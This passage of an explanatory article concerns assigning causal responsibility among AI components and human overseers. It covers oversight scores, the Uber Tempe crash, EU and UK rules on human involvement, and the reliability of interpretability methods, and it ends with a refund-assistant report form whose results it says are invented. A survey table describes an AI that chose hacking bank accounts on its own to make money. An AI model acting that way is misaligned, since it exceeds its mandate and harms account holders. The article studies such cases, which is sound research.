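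The human ignores the alarm, but there was a signal, and the mistake costs 20 points. Any correct decision gains 10 points and a false positive loses 10. With an 8% chance of a signal, ignoring the alarm had an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, against −8.4 for acting on it. The decision therefore scores 1 for reasonableness despite the bad outcome.

Separating the two questions is useful, because investigators who know the outcome may easily mistake bad luck for bad judgment. But the 79% describes an ideal reasoner, so it would be the same if the human had acted on the alarm or had never looked at the reading. The second measure also depends on the units. An action worth one dollar less than the best one scores e⁻¹, or 0.37, when the investigator counts in dollars, but almost 0 in cents, so an investigator should report the expected values themselves.

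### How other people judge the human

People often assign more responsibility to a human operator than these measures indicate. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli dairy where sensors report when a milk container is empty and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports that a full container is empty.

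An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Climbing up to look costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full container costs about 5,040. Even when an operator thinks an alert is false, he has only about a 0.2% chance of being right, so it is cheaper to flush after every alert. An operator who always does this has a ResQu score of 0.

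Douer and colleagues told five members of staff about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, which a shift supervisor had pumped in half an hour earlier. The control-room operator among the five thought the man bore little responsibility for the loss. The other four, including the chief financial officer, held him highly responsible. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation.

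Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, and the four critics may have been right. Pressing the button was a but-for cause of the loss, since the milk would have survived if the operator had waited. The score of 0 is his average contribution under a policy of always obeying, so it doesn't contradict that verdict. The supervisor in the survey also said the operator could have called his colleague, who knew the container was full. A phone call would have been much easier than a climb, but the calculation did not include it.

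When the other party is an AI, people's judgments depend heavily on who chose the harmful means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* asked participants to rate how far a user and an AI system had each caused a theft from bank accounts, on a scale from 0 to 100. About 50 people judged each version:

| What happened | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82.0 | 62.2 |
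| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

In the first version, participants thought that removing either party would have affected the chance of the theft about equally, yet they rated the user as more of a cause. Their causal ratings therefore reflected more than a but-for test. Another experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out. Participants then judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both had performed the same actions. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI. None of these humans was reviewing the AI's work, so the results apply only indirectly to an overseer, but they suggest that an investigator should not use witnesses' opinions to decide how much H contributed.

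### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had three components that might have prevented the collision: Uber's driving software, emergency brakes built in by Volvo, and a human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
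| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
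| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It could predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had classified and tracked them as pedestrians. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking after false alarms. When the delay ended, the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not merely make one less severe.

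Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems.

Removing the operator in a thought experiment tells us almost nothing. The car would have hit Herzberg at about the same speed with nobody in the seat. As with a monitor that should have blocked a draft and didn't, the investigator has to insert the missing action. The NTSB's report contains evidence on what would have happened with each of the three components working:

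| Change | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| An attentive operator | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| Volvo's brakes switched on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 miles per hour in the other three |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and no collision |

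Volvo ran the brake simulations itself, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle and including no response from the operator. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and in the 17 successful runs the car slowed enough for Herzberg to get past. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and may also have overestimated the braking. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce speed by up to 28 miles per hour for a pedestrian, or 30 for a cyclist. A car travelling at about 43 would therefore still be going at least 13, whereas the simulations gave a speed of less than 10. But the general conclusion is supported by a physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

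Uber's simulation is weaker evidence of how much the operator contributed to the collision, because its engineers had changed the software after the crash and knew what the original version had missed. It does show that better perception and braking could have prevented the collision without her intervening.

If these estimates are right, any one of the three changes would probably have saved Herzberg, so each failure was a but-for cause. Each also has a degree of responsibility of 1, so this measure doesn't rank one above another. The NTSB, however, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The counterfactuals alone cannot produce that ranking, but it is consistent with watching the road being the operator's main duty.

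Chiodo and colleagues stress that the operator received her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone who waited for an alert to prevent the crash. The NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds is compatible with this because it applies to an operator who was watching the road, who probably could have prevented it. Uber's design depended on operators watching, but the NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and become less attentive as it gets more reliable.

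Uber could have measured whether its operators were watching, because cameras filmed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. But supervisors rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car in autumn 2017. An operator who never intervened would have a ResQu score of 0, the same as the dairy worker who always followed the sensor. Following the sensor was that worker's best policy, so the score alone cannot show whether an overseer has failed.

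### Legal tests of human involvement

Courts and regulators also have to decide when a human's part in a decision is more than a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people's ability to repay, and lenders then decided whether to offer them a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if the lender has the formal power to decide otherwise.

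Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of the facts, according to which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". That is evidence about the override rate, but it doesn't show whether a lender draws on the score, because a lender that investigated every applicant independently and nearly always agreed with SCHUFA would refuse the same people. A more direct test would be to change only the score in a copy of an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes. Chiodo and colleagues emphasise that the lender's staff considered no other data relevant to creditworthiness. On that reading, the court was asking something close to Douer and Meyer's question of how much information the human supplied.

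Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A reviewer could meet all these conditions without ever overriding an output. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

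The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets no minimum override rate, so a company whose reviewers rarely disagree with its model needs other evidence that they are meaningfully involved. Records of what reviewers decided before seeing the model's output, and of whether they caught planted errors, would help. A high ResQu score would not be enough, because a reviewer who decided at random could also get one.

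## Checking a verdict before relying on it

Suppose the shop's engineer reports that M caused a refund, or that a few attention heads inside M did. Before anyone replaces M or bills its supplier, the shop should check that the result reflects the system and not just the way the engineer tested it. Most of the evidence about how such verdicts fail comes from tests on neural networks, which researchers can repeat thousands of times, but the same faults can occur in the refund assistant.

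### States the system never enters

An intervention may put a component into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. The resulting output may then reveal little about how the system normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens when individual neurons are patched. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from its centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural states. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Patching is certain to avoid this only if the neurons' natural values can occur in every combination.

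Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of altering activations in Llama language models: adding an average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping values along learned directions. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. That alone doesn't make the results wrong. If h is a layer's natural state, v is the displacement and W is the next set of weights, the network computes W(h + v) = Wh + Wv, so a displacement for which Wv = 0 has no effect on the result.

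Other displacements are harmful. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network with three hidden units, which puts an input in class A if the units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
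| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both shifted states as A, but this doesn't show that the experiment found what distinguishes the classes, because the first state becomes A only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. The shift can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal between 0.75 and 1 turns the shifted state into a third class, C, although a signal of that strength never produces C naturally.

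Grant and colleagues point out that the switch to A disappears if the experimenter moves the shifted state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. This correction isn't a reliable test by itself, because the nearest point in this network is the midpoint, where all three units are silent, and the network wouldn't classify that as A either. The correction also cancels the effect on the second B state, which had worked through a unit that natural A states use.

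Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty while the experimenter is learning which directions to swap. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, using the penalty instead of the usual objective cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, kept accuracy above 99%, and gave better results on classes left out of training. A smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, though, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless, because the answer depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

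An engineer can look for warning signs by measuring how far the patched state lies from natural ones, listing any units that become active only after patching, and repeating the test in other contexts. She can also isolate the part of the change made by patching that moves the state away from nearby natural states, and add it to the activations from ordinary inputs. If the output changes, that part is affecting the result.

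The refund assistant can enter unnatural states too. An engineer who removes M and keeps R switched off sends V an empty draft. If V has never received one, it might score the draft 0.9 and pass the case to H, who might approve the refund after reading the customer's request. M would then look unimportant only because H approved the refund, although H was not involved in the original one. The engineer could find the problem in the log, where H's value would change from "none" to "approve", and correct it by holding H at "none" as well.

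### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's variables to neurons so that intervening on a variable had the same effect as intervening on its matched neurons, and both algorithms had such matches.

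As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

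Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. That may be enough for an operator who wants M to stop approving certain requests, but it won't be enough for a supplier whose component is blamed. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Their networks were far simpler than language models, but anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales would have to show why.

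Another reply is that circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common tokens. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. The tests detected the difference in six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components. Insensitive tests alone are therefore unlikely to explain the finding of a single mechanism for rare and common tokens.

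It can help to test what lies outside a proposed circuit as well as the circuit itself. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, patching in any of several circuits restored the behaviour equally well, and corrupting any of them destroyed it equally well. Patching everything outside each circuit singled out one set of neurons, but different sets of connections between those neurons still had identical scores.

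Some rival explanations make the same predictions for every input that the system normally receives. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a computation with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A simplified causal model that attributes the output to the other input can still pass the formal test for a valid simplification and predict every output correctly. It fails only if the inputs are made to differ. In the shop, M might rely on the purchase date that the customer types, while the engineer thinks it relies on the date in the order record. If the dates always match, past requests can't show which explanation is right, so the engineer has to copy a request and change one of the dates.

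A commenter on the puzzle replied that an explanation may hold only for certain inputs, as long as it includes that condition, which here is that the two inputs are equal. The post's author answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation. The condition is still worth reporting, so the shop knows that the verdict may fail when a customer gives a false date.

### Scores that depend on the method

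Researchers often cite a faithfulness score as evidence for a circuit. The score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which had scored 87%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%. Replacing ablated values with values from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position in the sentence.

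The result also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The paper compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

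Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just the connections their search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that this had an even larger effect, raising the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Benchmarks have made methods easier to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed the inputs that supply replacement values and tested circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. It also replaced faithfulness with two scores, one for how well a circuit does the task and one for how closely it matches the full model's behavior, including its mistakes. A circuit without the heads that push against the right name might therefore do well on the first score and badly on the second. The best methods either estimated the effect of each part or learned which parts to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP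 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. These results show which methods work best under an agreed procedure, but users still have to decide whether that procedure answers their question.

Agreed procedures don't remove the variation between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated each connection's exact effect on individual sentences from the name task and found that it varied greatly from sentence to sentence. Small changes in the sample or settings then produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating the whole search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap. Some of the variation may come from mixing sentence templates, since *Demystifying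 Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates activate different circuits. This is a reason to analyse each template separately.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such choices change the conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, so Mahale turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might file, such as "early layers, distributed". The study used the name task in GPT-2 small and 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, of which 7,561 produced a statement. Two of those chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, mainly to late layers.

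Much of the disagreement came from differences in the circuits' size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers mattered most, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. This figure, from one small model and one task, is fairer but still high for evidence that two auditors should be able to reproduce.

Mahale also argues that these circuits were not different versions of one mechanism, because they tended to be right on different sentences. Cohen's kappa for the agreement between them was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, so many were probably little better than guessing. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few mistakes.

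Mahale's proposed check is still useful. Before starting, the analyst lists every setting that a competent person could defend, and afterwards reports what share of them led to the stated conclusion. In the study, the most common statement reached 41.1%, while even the most lenient standard required 80%. The shop's engineer has fewer choices to make and can report them all, including whether she replaced M's approval with a refusal or with no answer.

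### The cause and the best place for a repair

Even a correct verdict may lead to the wrong repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied causal tracing, a form of denoising that locates facts in a language model. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restores the clean activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Other researchers had used the results to choose which layer to edit to make a model state a different fact.

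Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited each fact at several layers. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice, were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These edits succeeded almost everywhere, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. At layer 6, they achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage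 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Tracing shows where a fact passes through the network, not where an edit would work best.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to the location of a behaviour, is unreliable too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a standard steering method, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when they optimised the edits for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then optimised edits to 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. A fair comparison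 therefore has to optimise edits to other locations as thoroughly as edits to the suspected one.

The shop should test a proposed repair separately from the verdict. If M misreads an order date and approves a mistaken refund, adding a rule that checks each approval against the order record may work better than retraining M. Researchers who edit facts in a model test whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rewording, and whether answers about similar subjects stay the same. The repaired assistant should refuse the mistaken refund however the customer words the request, and still pay valid refunds.

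### A report form

A short form can record what an investigator did and make missing checks obvious. It should allow the answer "no component", because language-model judges have blamed a component even for accidents that no component caused.

An easy negative control can make a poor result look convincing. In Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions, patching 12 selected neurons often changed the answer, while patching 12 random neurons never did. But giving the selected neurons values from an unrelated question also removed a median of 85% to 92% of the original answer's lead in the three models. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original answer, which the comparison with random neurons could not have shown. For attention heads, a good control is a set of wrong heads whose removal does similar damage.

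The form below covers the original refund, which M approved while R was on standby. The test results are invented, and the intervals are 95% intervals for the approval rate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and contrast | The output is "approve", whatever its time or wording. The contrasts for M's approval are no answer and a refusal. |
| Components listed | M, R, V and H. The list leaves out the shop's refund policy and the people who wrote it. |
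| Backups searched for | R, which runs if M returns nothing, and H, who can approve a blocked draft. The log shows that neither acted. |
| Kind of intervention | The engineer replaced M's answer in a copy of the system that could not send money. |
| What was held fixed | The request, order record and software versions in every run. R and H at "none" only where stated. |
| Repeats and interval | 20 runs of each version. Unchanged: 20 approvals (84% to 100%). M removed: 20 approvals (84% to 100%). M removed, with R and H at "none": 0 approvals (0% to 16%). M refuses: 0 approvals (0% to 16%). |
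| Negative controls | With R and H at "none" but M in place, all 20 runs ended in approval, so holding R and H fixed does not itself stop refunds. |
| Test on fresh inputs | The engineer predicted the output for 50 new requests with M removed and R running. She was right about 48. In the other two cases, V blocked R's letter. |
| Rival explanations | "R also supplied the approval": the delivery record rules this out. "The shop pays whatever the draft decides": the runs in which M refused rule this out. |
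| What was not tested | Which part of M produced the approval, what H would have decided, and whether M drafts differently if nobody mentions V. |

These entries support the verdict that M's approval was an actual cause of the refund, and that R would have approved the refund if M had returned nothing. The two wrong predictions do not change that verdict, because V passed R's letter in all 20 runs of the original request with M removed. The wrong predictions do suggest that V responds to a draft's wording as well as its decision. The engineer should add the wording to the causal model before using the model to judge other refunds.
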